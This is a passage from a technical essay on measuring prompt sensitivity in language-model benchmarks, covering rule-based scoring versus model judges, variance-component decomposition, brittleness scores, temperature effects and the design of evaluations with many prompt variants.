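The main evidence that scoring rules exaggerate prompt sensitivity comes from Hua and colleagues. They tested four open models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash), all at temperature zero. GPT-4o wrote 12 templates by paraphrasing the original prompts. Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, GPQA Diamond and OpenbookQA, which is another set of school science questions). The others were NarrativeQA (questions about a story), MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA.

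Hua and colleagues scored the replies by rule wherever a rule existed, and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the rule compared the probabilities of the options. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 with the rule to 0.005 with the judge. With the rule, its accuracy ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 90%, its average with the judge. A standard deviation of 0.28 is so large for that range that most templates must have scored near one end or the other. For example, three templates at 25% and nine at 90% would give almost exactly this value.

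So the rule probably worked under some templates and failed completely under others, possibly because of differences in answer format. Four of the 12 templates number the options instead of lettering them, and some include an instruction to begin the reply with words such as "I have chosen option". Hua and colleagues report that switching from letters to numbers was enough to reverse the order of the four open models.

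The table gives the mean Spearman correlation between the model rankings under different templates. The first two columns of numbers always compare the same models.

| Benchmark | Rule | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (four open models) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (four open models) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond (four open models) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
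| NarrativeQA (LLaMA-3.1 and the commercial models) | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH (all seven) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA (all seven) | no rule | no rule | 0.81 |

On NarrativeQA, the scoring rule counts the words that the reply shares with the correct answer. If the answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", one of the two words matches and the reply gets half the points. A template that changes how the model writes numbers would therefore change the model's score.

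On MATH, a careful rule-based scoring program gave rankings as stable as the judge's. It simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equal, so it recognises a correct answer in several forms. The prompts also contained solved examples that showed the model how to mark its final answer.

Hua and colleagues repeated the comparison with two older models. With the judge, Llama-2-7B's standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018, and its mean accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.9%. Mistral-7B's standard deviation fell from 0.039 to 0.010, and its mean rose by less than two points. The larger changes for Llama-2-7B are consistent with an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, which tested the same two models and found that Llama-2-7B's letter probabilities disagreed more with its written answers than Mistral-7B's did.

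### How much sensitivity remains

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. They make a convincing case against letter probabilities, but the judge may not account for all of the drop in measured sensitivity. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they changed two things at once, scoring the written reply instead of the letter probabilities and using a judge instead of a rule. *Look at the Text* (2024) had already found that written answers were more robust to prompt changes than first-token probabilities. Reading the reply with a good extraction rule might have removed most of the false sensitivity, as the result on MATH suggests.

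Some sensitivity remained when people marked the answers. Correctness still changed at least once for 27% of questions. The share was 12% on SimpleQA, 32% on MATH and nearly half on GPQA Diamond.

Rating errors could explain part of this. If raters mark 1% of replies wrongly and at random, 11% of stable questions will seem to change somewhere across 12 replies. Each rater marked 3,600 replies in about six hours, or one every six seconds, which is enough time to compare multiple-choice letters but fast for judging answers about a novel. Raters agreed only moderately on NarrativeQA, with a kappa of 0.69. On GPQA Diamond the kappa was 0.91, so rating errors are unlikely to account for most of the changes there. Gemma-2, the model tested on GPQA Diamond, may have been guessing on many of the questions, and a small change in the prompt can easily change a guess.

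The study also varied only the templates. On SimpleQA, most of these just put a sentence such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question" before an unchanged question. Stable scores under such templates are weak evidence of what happens when the question itself changes, as it did in Faghih and colleagues' study. All seven models in the main experiment date from 2024 or early 2025, and the four open ones are small. Newer models may well be steadier, but the study can't show whether they are.

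A judge that accepts unusual formats can also hide a failure that matters. Suppose a company's software searches the model's reply for "Answer: B". If the model writes "The second option is right", a judge accepts the reply but the software finds no answer, so the strict rule gives the more relevant score for the company. A study can report correctness and format separately, for example "80% correct, 93% in the requested format".

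Model judges also make mistakes. When Hua and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with those of human raters, agreement was almost perfect on the multiple-choice benchmarks and SimpleQA (kappa of at least 0.98), lower on MATH (0.86) and only moderate on NarrativeQA (0.67). The choice of judge also affected measured sensitivity for at least one model. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.020 across templates when it judged its own replies, compared with 0.005 when GPT-4o mini judged them. If the Gemini judge had scored accuracy about 7 percentage points too low on a single template, that would explain nearly all of the difference.

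Judges can also be too generous. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) switched to extracting the chosen option and matching it exactly after a human check showed that the judge gave too much credit on a multiple-choice benchmark. Extraction failed for 1.5% of 345,600 replies overall, for at most 4.2% with any one model, and for between 1.1% and 2.1% across the required reply languages. Prompt-sensitivity studies should likewise report extraction failure rates for each prompt variant.

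### Judges respond to wording too

A judge is a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on how the tester words its instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this for 25 judges on 880 items. For each item, they gave the judge two wordings of the same instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and ran each wording twice. They then calculated

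loss = agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings.

Subtracting this way keeps a judge's ordinary inconsistency from counting as sensitivity to wording. The table gives the average loss for each task, in percentage points.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | Yes or no | 5.7 |
| Which reply is better? | A or B | 4.5 |
| Which passage is more relevant? | A or B | 3.4 |
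| How coherent is the summary? | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |

Much of the large loss for coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a verdict more ways to change. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points. Where possible, marking answers right or wrong is therefore less likely to create false sensitivity than rating them on a scale.

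The yes/no task is the closest to marking answers, and on that task the loss ranged from 1.2 to 14.0 points across judges. These figures may overstate the loss for a judge like Hua and colleagues', which is given the correct answer and doesn't have to determine whether a statement is true. None of the judges were OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions were equivalent.

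The loss in agreement between repeats and rewordings is misleading when a judge's ratings often vary across repeats of the same prompt. On coherence, Llama-3-8B gave the same rating in every repeat but in only 66.8% of cases across wordings, a loss of 33.2 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same rating in 67.0% of repeats and 61.6% of cases across wordings, a loss of 5.4 points. DeepSeek's rating is more likely to change when the instruction is reworded, even though its smaller loss makes it look far less sensitive. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the loss when repeats agree less than 90% of the time.

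Smaller studies also find effects, though their size varies. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which covers judges of how AI agents use software tools, found that changing the format of the judge's prompt moved its alignment score by more than 5 points, while changing the temperature moved it by at most 0.6. The size of the format effect varied with the judge and target model, and on hard queries its direction could change too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one judge preferred the same reply under both prompt wordings on 8 of 10 questions, and another did so on 7. Ten questions are too few to tell us much, and one wording also asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the two prompts differed in more than phrasing.

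Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, approached the problem with a method from educational testing. Item response theory separates the quality of a student from the properties of the exam question. Here the reply takes the place of the student, and each wording of the judge's prompt takes the place of a question. The model is

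P(Y_pj ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk))),

where Y_pj is the rating that reply j gets under prompt p, and θ_j is the reply's underlying quality, which is the same for all prompts. The threshold β_pk is the quality at which a rating of k or higher becomes more likely than not, and α_p is how sharply the judge distinguishes good replies from bad ones under that prompt.

Choi and colleagues compared each original prompt with three altered versions, one with typos in five words, one with three extra line breaks and one with five synonyms. For each prompt, they calculated how much the estimated quality varied among replies with the same rating. They then divided the standard deviation of this figure across the four prompts by its mean, and counted results up to 0.10 as consistent. They also required at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality to reflect real differences between replies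 rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash met both on the five-point correctness rating, the criterion most relevant to marking answers. GPT-4o narrowly missed the first standard on that rating, with 0.11. A judge could also meet the first standard and still be stricter under one wording than another. If a typo made a judge rate every reply one point lower, most replies that had shared a rating would still share one, so the measure would hardly change.

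More detailed instructions usually made the judges more consistent. Having the judge also reason step by step had mixed results, although Choi and colleagues report it as a further improvement. On ratings of dialogue, adding reasoning reduced GPT-4o's inconsistency for naturalness from 0.10 to 0.01. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B became less consistent on all five criteria, though the changes for Gemini were small. A tester therefore can't assume that a more elaborate judge prompt will produce more consistent ratings.

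A prompt-sensitivity study normally varies the target's prompts and keeps the judge's instructions fixed, so the judge's sensitivity to its own wording doesn't directly create differences between variants. But if a small change in the instructions flips a verdict, the reply was probably borderline, and a small change in the reply's phrasing might flip the verdict too. Such flips matter most for item consistency, because even rare random errors, whether from a judge model or a human rater, make many stable items appear to change. They affect the average score much less because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, which may be why rewording the judge's instructions hardly changed Messing's average safety ratings.

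### Checking the scoring before trusting the result

To find out whether a study's scoring creates false sensitivity, a tester can score the same replies by rule, by judge and by hand, then compare the sensitivity measured with each. The tester should save every reply in full and set the length limit high enough that none gets cut off, so that all three methods are applied to identical text.

The sample should contain the same items under every variant, because a random selection of replies can't show whether the result on an item changes. Hua and colleagues designed their human check this way. The people marking the replies shouldn't know which variant produced a reply or how the other methods scored it. Two people should mark each reply, with a third to settle disagreements.

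Suppose that a tester does this for 200 items and three variants and gets these accuracies:

| Scoring method | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 79% | 78% | 62% | 17 points |
| Judge | 81% | 81% | 80% | 1 point |
| People | 81% | 80% | 76% | 5 points |

Most of the 17-point spread comes from the rule, which rejects many correct replies to variant 3. The judge fixes this but is too lenient. Its score for variant 3 is 4 points higher than the human score, so it accepts at least eight wrong replies. Reading those replies should show why. Perhaps variant 3 leads the model to mention several options, and the judge accepts any reply that contains the right one.

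The tester can then fix the scoring rule, the judge's instructions, or both, and repeat the comparison on new items, because the revised scoring may work only on the replies used to fix it. The tester can also run the judge with a second wording of its instructions. If the target model's measured sensitivity changes noticeably, the judge isn't stable enough for that study.

For multiple-choice tests, a useful compromise between a rule and a judge is to have a model only extract the chosen option and a program compare it with the answer key. *Promptception* (2025), a study of prompt sensitivity in models that handle images, used text patterns first and turned to GPT-4o mini only when they failed. The extracting model doesn't need to be given the correct answer, so it can't favour replies that resemble it. It could still solve the question itself when a reply contains no clear choice, so its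 instructions should let it return "no answer".

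## Separating the effect of wording from other noise

Even with sound variants and accurate scoring, a model may get an item right under one wording and wrong under another purely by chance. To find out how much of the variation comes from wording, researchers have to divide the variance of the results into parts, one for each source, called variance components.

### The variance of a right-or-wrong answer

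Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the share of answers that are correct. A correct answer lies 1 − p above the mean and a wrong one lies p below it, so the average squared distance is

Var(Y) = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This is 0.25 for a model with 50% accuracy, 0.21 at 70% and 0.09 at 90%.

The law of total variance lets us split this number. If we sort the answers into groups, the total variance equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within the groups. Suppose we group the answers by item, and write p_i for the share of correct answers on item i across all wordings and repeats. Then

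Var(Y) = Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)],

where E means the average over items. The variance of the p_i is large when the model finds some items easy and others hard. The variation within items comes from everything else, which includes both wording and chance.

To separate wording from chance, we need smaller groups. Let p_iv be the probability that the model answers item i correctly under variant v. We could find it by running the same prompt a very large number of times. Now

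Var(Y) = Var(p_iv) + E[p_iv(1 − p_iv)].

The average of p_iv(1 − p_iv) is the replicate variance, which is the variation between runs of exactly the same prompt. An item contributes 0.25 if the model is as likely to be right as wrong, and 0 if its result never changes.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, goes on to split the variance of the probabilities for a set of models answering a set of items. The same steps work for variants and items. With p_v for the average under variant v,

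p_iv − p = (p_i − p) + (p_v − p) + (p_iv − p_i − p_v + p).

The three brackets are the effect of the item, the effect of the variant and the item-by-variant interaction. Suppose that average accuracy is 70%, one item averages 80% and one variant averages 75%. We would expect 85% for that item under that variant. If the model actually gets it right 60% of the time, the interaction is −25 points. When every item appears under every variant, the products of different effects average to zero, so the variances simply add:

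Var(Y) = V_item + V_variant + V_interaction + V_replicate.

The effect of wording is V_variant plus V_interaction. V_variant measures how much average accuracy differs between wordings, and V_interaction covers gains on some items that cancel losses on others.

Models A and B, the two hypothetical models that always score 50%, both have a total variance of 0.25. If repeating a prompt never changes their results, all of Model A's variance comes from items and all of Model B's comes from the interaction. The variant component is zero for both, which is why they had the same spread.

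But a single run of each prompt can't establish that Model B is sensitive to wording. A model that flipped a coin for every answer could produce the same table, and then the whole 0.25 would be replicate variance. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that with only one response per combination, the interaction can't be separated from chance.

### The brittleness score

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues split the variance into only two parts. For each model and benchmark, D is the variance of the items' average results across the prompt changes, and P is the average variance within an item. A model's brittleness score is

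brittleness = Σ_b P_b / Σ_b (D_b + P_b),

where the sums run over the benchmarks. A benchmark's score uses the same formula with sums over the models.

The score was about 50% for most of the open models, large and small, and over 25% for the commercial ones. By benchmark, it was above 50% for MMLU and GPQA. On TruthfulQA, LogiQA, MathQA and ARC, differences between items accounted for most of the variance.

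Romanou and colleagues attribute the high scores on MMLU and GPQA to saturation, meaning that many models now have similar knowledge of the material and differ mainly in how well they cope with altered prompts. This is plausible for MMLU. On GPQA, guessing could have the same effect for the weaker models, because a model that doesn't know the answers and picks whichever option the wording favours has little variance between items.

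Because the score is a ratio, it can also be nearly the same for very different models. Suppose one model is always right on 96 of 100 items and is right under half the wordings on the other four. Its total variance is 0.0196, of which 0.01 lies within items, so its brittleness score is 51%. A second model is always right on 40 items, always wrong on 15 and right under half the wordings on the remaining 45. Its score is 48%, although wording affects more than ten times as many items.

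The two-part split also combines shifts in average accuracy with changes that cancel across items. We can estimate the size of the shifts from the published averages. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy over the six multiple-choice benchmarks has a standard deviation of about 2 points across the original prompts and the 15 changes. The variant component is therefore about 0.0004, or roughly 0.2% of the total variance of about 0.18. Averaging over benchmarks hides some of the shifts, but even a standard deviation of 10 points would give a variance of only 0.01. Nearly all of Claude's score must therefore come from the interaction and from chance.

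Romanou and colleagues ran each item only once under each change, so their study can't show how much of the measured variance is due to chance. P therefore includes the variance between repeated runs, and they describe it as an upper bound on the variance due to the prompt changes. The bound applies only to the changes they tested, since other rewordings could have larger effects. Their full derivation has a separate term for variance between runs, which they assume is negligible when the model's choice of text is nearly deterministic. They did run Claude at temperature zero.

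The assumption may be roughly right, but the way they collected answers makes it less safe. The instructions let models reason before answering, with a limit of 32,768 tokens for the whole reply, and one different token early in a long chain of reasoning can lead to a different answer. The scoring program also read only the option inside a special answer tag. If a model sometimes omitted the tag, the missing answers presumably counted as wrong and added to P as well.

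### A model that wording doesn't affect

A made-up example shows how large the error from single runs can be. A model takes a test of 100 items. It is always right on 60 and always wrong on 20. On the other 20 it has an even chance of being right, whatever the wording. Its average accuracy is 70%, so its total variance is 0.21. The components are

V_item = 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.7² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.16,

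V_replicate = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05,

and both wording components are zero.

Now a tester runs each item once under each of many variants. On the 20 uncertain items, the results change from variant to variant. The variance within items is about 0.05, so the brittleness score is 0.05/0.21, or 24%, even though the model isn't sensitive to wording at all. If the tester divides by the number of variants when computing each item's variance, the expected score is about 22% with 16 variants and 12% with two.

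The 24% is close to the figure for the commercial models in *Brittlebench*, so without replicates the study can't rule out that their sensitivity is all chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the open models. To reach one half with no effect of wording, a model would need an even chance on something like 45 of 100 items, which is hard to believe if its output is nearly deterministic.

Running each prompt more than once lets the tester separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. On an uncertain item, two runs of the same prompt disagree half the time, as often as runs of two different prompts, so the difference in wording does not explain the disagreement.

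For the calculation, suppose the tester runs every combination of item and variant R times and averages the R results. Let V_between be the variance of these averages across the variants of one item, averaged over items. Chance still affects the averages, but only 1/R as much, so

V_variant + V_interaction = V_between − V_replicate/R.

The tester estimates V_replicate from the differences between runs of the same prompt, dividing by R − 1. In the example, the expected values with many variants are:

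| Runs of each prompt | V_between | Apparent share due to wording | Share after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 24% | Impossible to calculate |
| 2 | 0.025 | 14% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.010 | 6% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 3% | 0% |

Averaging reduces the error, but removing it requires the subtraction. In a real sample, the result will be close to zero and sometimes slightly negative.

More items won't correct the error, because each uncertain item adds the same bias. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports a version of this problem on MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. The paper used five answers per question to estimate how much the true difference between two models varies from question to question. Without a correction for the small number of answers, the estimate was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions resampled from the set.

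Repeating a whole study is expensive, but a tester can repeat a random sample of the items, as long as the sample includes every variant. Repeating only the original prompts could underestimate the noise, because a model may be less certain of its answers when the prompt contains typos or an unfamiliar layout.

### Why temperature zero hides the problem

Setting the temperature to zero makes the replicates agree, which leaves no chance variation to subtract. The model's uncertainty about its answer is unchanged, though, and now contributes to another component of the variation.

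Suppose an item has two possible answers, each a single letter, and the model's probability of answering correctly is 51% under half the wordings and 49% under the other half. If the model samples its answers according to these probabilities, wording hardly matters. The interaction between item and wording contributes 0.0001 to the item's variance, while chance variation between replicates contributes almost 0.25. At temperature zero, the model always picks the more probable answer, so it is always right under half the wordings and always wrong under the other half. The replicate variance is then zero, and the interaction contributes 0.25.

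If all 20 uncertain items in the earlier example behaved like this, the brittleness score would again be 24%, and replicates would confirm that the effect comes from wording. That score is correct for a company that runs the model at temperature zero, but it is badly misleading for users who get sampled answers, because a change of wording moves their chance of a correct answer by only two percentage points.

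The uncertainty can also appear in the item component. If the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly under every wording, it is always right at temperature zero. The item then looks easy and perfectly stable, although a user who samples answers would get a wrong one 40% of the time.

Wang found this kind of shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise came from the model giving different answers to the same question. At 0.2, most came from differences between questions, but the total noise was about the same. The experiment didn't vary the wording, so it doesn't show how much of the noise would have moved into the interaction.

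Messing points out that, at temperature zero, a reasoning model can lock in early choices during a long chain of reasoning that don't reflect its usual range of answers. It is therefore safer to run a study at the temperature users will have, and to include replicates at any temperature, since they can differ even at zero.

### How much results vary between runs

Wang measured noise for many pairs of models on many benchmarks. The analysis splits the total variance into data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. When two models A and B answer the same questions,

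Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance is large if the models tend to get the same questions wrong, as most current models do. Much of the variation between questions then cancels, but the prediction noise remains.

On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the standard error from prediction noise was typically around twice that from data noise. The gap was wider for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, data noise was about a sixth as large as prediction noise.

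Averaging several answers per question can therefore make a comparison much more precise. Wang calculates the score difference needed for statistical significance when two models each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming tasks. The difference must be about 12 points if the analysis ignores the pairing and uses one answer per task, but only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

Two wordings given to one model are an even closer pair than two models, because most items are about equally hard under both. In the example of the model that wording doesn't affect, the item variance cancels completely. If the tester runs two wordings once each on the 100 items, the difference in accuracy has a standard deviation of

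√(2 × 0.05 / 100) = 0.032,

or 3.2 points. A gap of 3 points between two templates would therefore be unremarkable. With ten runs of each prompt, the standard deviation falls to 1 point.

Wang's results all come from tests that mark answers right or wrong. At low temperatures, data noise can be larger than prediction noise. Wang also counts prompt formatting as one possible source of prediction noise, so a study of wording would have to break prediction noise down further.

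### Ten prompts that aren't paraphrases

Run-to-run variation can be much larger in open-ended tasks. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and ran each one 100 times per model, which produced 12,000 replies. An automatic system rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the team counted the ideas in each reply.

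| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | 10.56% | 33.70% |

(The paper doesn't give the interaction for the number of ideas. The 10.83% is what remains after the other three shares.)

Most of the prompts behind the 36% ask for different things, so the figure is weaker evidence of prompt sensitivity than it appears. Only one prompt is a plain baseline. Five use prompting strategies, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet or warning it to avoid generic ideas. These five ask for more original answers, so higher originality shows that the model followed its instructions.

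The other four prompts make smaller changes to the phrasing, format, order of information and spelling. Among these four and the baseline, the variance between the prompts' average originality scores is about a seventh of the variance among all ten. Recalculating the components from the published averages puts the prompt's share at roughly 10%.

Even some of the smaller changes aren't pure paraphrases. The format variant forbids titles and colons. The phrasing variant asks for ideas that "go beyond typical uses", and it raised average originality from 3.49 to 3.63. A gain appeared in all 12 models, each with 100 runs per prompt, which is very unlikely to be chance, although Haase and colleagues describe the four variants as on a par with the baseline. The added request is a more natural explanation for the gain than sensitivity to synonyms.

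The results for repeated runs are more useful here, because they don't depend on whether the prompts are equivalent. With the baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 listed 216 ideas on average, with a standard deviation of 132. Someone who ran two wordings once each could easily see one list twice as long as the other and attribute the difference to the wording.

The study also used only one object, the plastic bottle. We can't tell whether a prompt that works well for bottles would work as well for bricks, so the measured prompt effect includes any item-by-variant interaction.

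### Messing's mixed model

Messing estimates the components for items, wordings, models and temperatures together, using a mixed model. In words, the equation is

score = overall mean + item + variant + temperature + model
+ item×variant + item×temperature + variant×temperature + item×model + variant×model
+ remainder for this combination + replicate noise.

Each term with a multiplication sign is an interaction. The "model" is the target model when the test has an answer key, and the judge when a judge rates the replies. The remainder covers interactions of three or more factors.

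The equation treats items and variants as random, meaning as samples from a larger set, so the conclusions should hold for others of the same kind. It treats temperatures and models as fixed because testers normally choose them on purpose. Restricted maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, then finds the sizes of the random components that best fit the scores.

The model assumes that the random effects are independent of each other and that interactions of three or more factors don't need their own terms. Messing tested the method on simulated data that broke the assumptions in four ways, and the bias stayed within 9%. In the MMLU and AILuminate data, the three-way interactions were statistically significant but too small to matter.

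The table gives each source's share of the variance of the estimated average score. The "judge or target model" is one of three target models on MMLU and one of three judges on AILuminate. For AILuminate, "wording" refers to the wording of the judge's instructions.

| Source | MMLU | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Items within a category | 72.2% | 20.8% |
| Items between categories | 7.7% | Under 5% |
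| Judge or target model | 6.7% | 43.8% |
| Item-by-judge or item-by-model interaction | 10.5% | 16.7% |
| Wording | 2.7% (all wording terms) | Under 0.5% (wording alone), 12.4% (prompt-by-judge interaction) |

The small effect of wording on AILuminate should be read alongside the 12.4%. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference to the average over the three judges, but it did affect individual judges. A wording that made one judge stricter could make another more lenient, and these effects cancelled in the average. They wouldn't cancel for a team that uses a single judge. According to the mixed model, the variance from the prompt-by-judge interaction would be three times as large for one judge as for the average of three.

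With only three judges, the 43.8% is a rough estimate. The three terms that involve judges accounted for 73% of the variance with the full panel, and between 68% and 83% when Messing repeated the analysis with each judge left out in turn, so the result doesn't depend on one odd judge.

The 2.7% for MMLU is uncertain because it is based on only four templates. If most of it comes from differences between the templates' average scores, and if such differences are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 28%. The 200 items and eight replicates barely narrow this interval, because they make each template's average more precise but don't add templates.

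The share for wording also depends on the scale of measurement. It rose to 6.1% when Messing analysed the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the scores themselves. On the log-odds scale, a change from 98% to 99% is much larger than one from 50% to 51%. Both shares are legitimate, but each is comparable only with published figures that use the same scale.

For AI agents, Messing counts the harness as a prompt variant. The harness is the software around the model, including the system prompt, the tools and the loop in which the agent works. Data from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work on a computer's command line, covered 17 models and six harnesses. The model-by-harness interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so a harness could easily raise one model's score relative to another's by several points. A harness changes much more than wording, though, so this figure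 doesn't belong in a list of paraphrase effects.

### How one half and 2.7% can both be right

The one half in *Brittlebench* and Messing's 2.7% differ partly because they have different denominators. One is the variance of a single response, and the other is the variance of an average over many responses.

To see how much this matters, take a model with variance components of 0.10 for items, 0.0001 for variants and 0.10 for their interaction, and assume that there is no replicate noise. The standard deviation between the variants' true average scores is then just 1 point. The tester runs 200 items under four variants and averages all 800 results. Averaging divides the item component by 200, the variant component by 4 and the interaction by 800:

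| Source | Variance of one response | Share | Variance of the average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.1000 | 50% | 0.000500 | 77% |
| Variants | 0.0001 | 0.05% | 0.000025 | 4% |
| Item-by-variant interaction | 0.1000 | 50% | 0.000125 | 19% |
| Total | 0.2001 | | 0.000650 | |

For the same model and the same answers, wording accounts for 50% of the variance of one response but only 23% of the variance of the average. The interaction shrinks most because its positive and negative effects largely cancel over 800 combinations, while the item component shrinks only with the number of items.

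The share for an average also depends on the size of the study. With 10,000 items and the same four variants, wording would account for 73%, because extra items don't reduce the variant component. The 2.7% therefore applies to a test with 200 items and four templates, and the share would probably be higher for the same templates on all of MMLU.

The different denominators explain the drop from 50% to 23% in this example, but not the large gap between 23% and Messing's 2.7%. Messing's denominator also includes differences between the target models, but leaving them out would only raise the 2.7% to about 3.3%. The rest of the gap must come from differences between the experiments.

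The prompt changes were very different. The four MMLU templates all asked for the answer in the same format, while Romanou and colleagues included heavy typos, missing words, padding and personas, which should cause more changes on individual items than rewording an instruction. They also tested different models, some much smaller than the commercial models people usually test.

The number of runs per prompt also differed. Messing ran each prompt eight times, which allowed a separate estimate of chance variation, and averaging the runs left very little of that variation in the mean. *Brittlebench* counts all of it as an effect of the prompt because it ran each prompt only once. None of the studies discussed here reports repeated runs of the *Brittlebench* prompts, so we can't say how much of the gap this explains.

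Other studies use denominators further removed from both. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school maths lessons. They define error as the squared gap between a model's rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils learned, and they attribute 15% of it to the choice of model and prompting strategy. That 15% describes how much these choices affect a model's ability to recognise good teaching, so it can't be compared with shares of the variance in correct answers.

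## How many variants to use and how to report the result

A design study uses variance components from a completed study to predict the error of studies that haven't been run. The tester runs a small pilot, estimates the components, and calculates the standard error of each design within budget before choosing one.

### Predicting the error of a design

If N items each run once under the same V template variants, the standard error of the average score is

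SE² = V_item/N + V_variant/V + V_interaction/(NV).

Replicate noise adds V_replicate/(NVR) for R runs of each prompt. Messing's full version also has terms for judges and temperatures.

If a model again has variance components of 0.10 for items, 0.0001 for template variants and 0.10 for their interaction, with no replicate noise, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.32 points for 20,000 items and one variant. The true standard error is 1.05 points, because it includes the 1-point standard deviation between templates. The usual 95% interval would therefore contain the model's average over templates only about 45% of the time.

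Suppose the tester can make up to 2,000 calls to the model. The table shows how much each component adds to SE² under three designs.

| Design | Items | Variants | Interaction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, each under the same 4 variants | 0.000200 | 0.000025 | 0.000050 | 1.66 points |
| 2,000 items, all under one variant | 0.000050 | 0.000100 | 0.000050 | 1.41 points |
| 2,000 items, each under one of 20 variants | 0.000050 | 0.000005 | 0.000050 | 1.02 points |

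Crossing items with variants, as in the top row, gives the worst result because the same question under a new wording adds less information than a new question. Spreading the items at random over 20 templates, 100 to each, takes the same number of calls as running all the items under one template. Using more than 20 templates helps little, since even 100 would lower the error only to 1.00.

Spreading also makes the standard error easy to compute. The tester averages the scores for each template, takes the standard deviation of the 20 averages and divides it by √20. With 20 averages, a 95% interval needs 2.09 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. In this example the averages would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, but most of that variation comes from differences between the items each template was tested on, so it would be wrong to report it as prompt sensitivity.

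Crossing, or running every item under every wording, is still necessary for some purposes. If each item appears under only one wording, a tester cannot separate the interaction between item and wording from differences in item difficulty, or calculate item consistency or a worst-case score. Crossing also makes it easier to find the best template, because it tests all templates on equally hard questions. A tester who mainly wants the average can spread most items across the wordings, with one wording per item, and cross a random subset.

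Item-level measures may need only a few wordings. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), using two wordings on half the questions brought every measure within 5 points of the full study's result in at least 95% of subsamples. This held for every model on SimpleQA, GSM8K, MMLU and a test of calling software functions. With more wordings, the share of questions that a model reliably gets right was the hardest measure to estimate.

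Crossing also makes sense when items are scarce or expensive. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) calculates when repeated runs of a coding problem are worth more than new problems. The same algebra applies to wordings if there are plenty of templates:

best number of wordings per item = √( (V_interaction / V_item) × (cost of a new item / cost of a call) ).

In the example, the two components are equal, so if a new item costs as much as 25 calls, the tester should run each item under five wordings. If new items cost almost nothing, one wording per item is best.

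When each item gets its own random paraphrase, no wording is shared by the whole test. The errors from wording then average out as the number of items grows, and the usual standard error already includes them. But if the generator makes all its paraphrases easier, that bias acts like a template effect, and generating more paraphrases doesn't shrink it.

When an item appears under several wordings, its results aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates the error by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. In the design with 500 items and four templates, treating the 2,000 results as independent gives a standard error of 1.00 points. Grouping them by item raises it to 1.58, and adding the template component gives the correct 1.66. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a larger increase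 on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where grouping related questions tripled the standard error.

### What a pilot can tell

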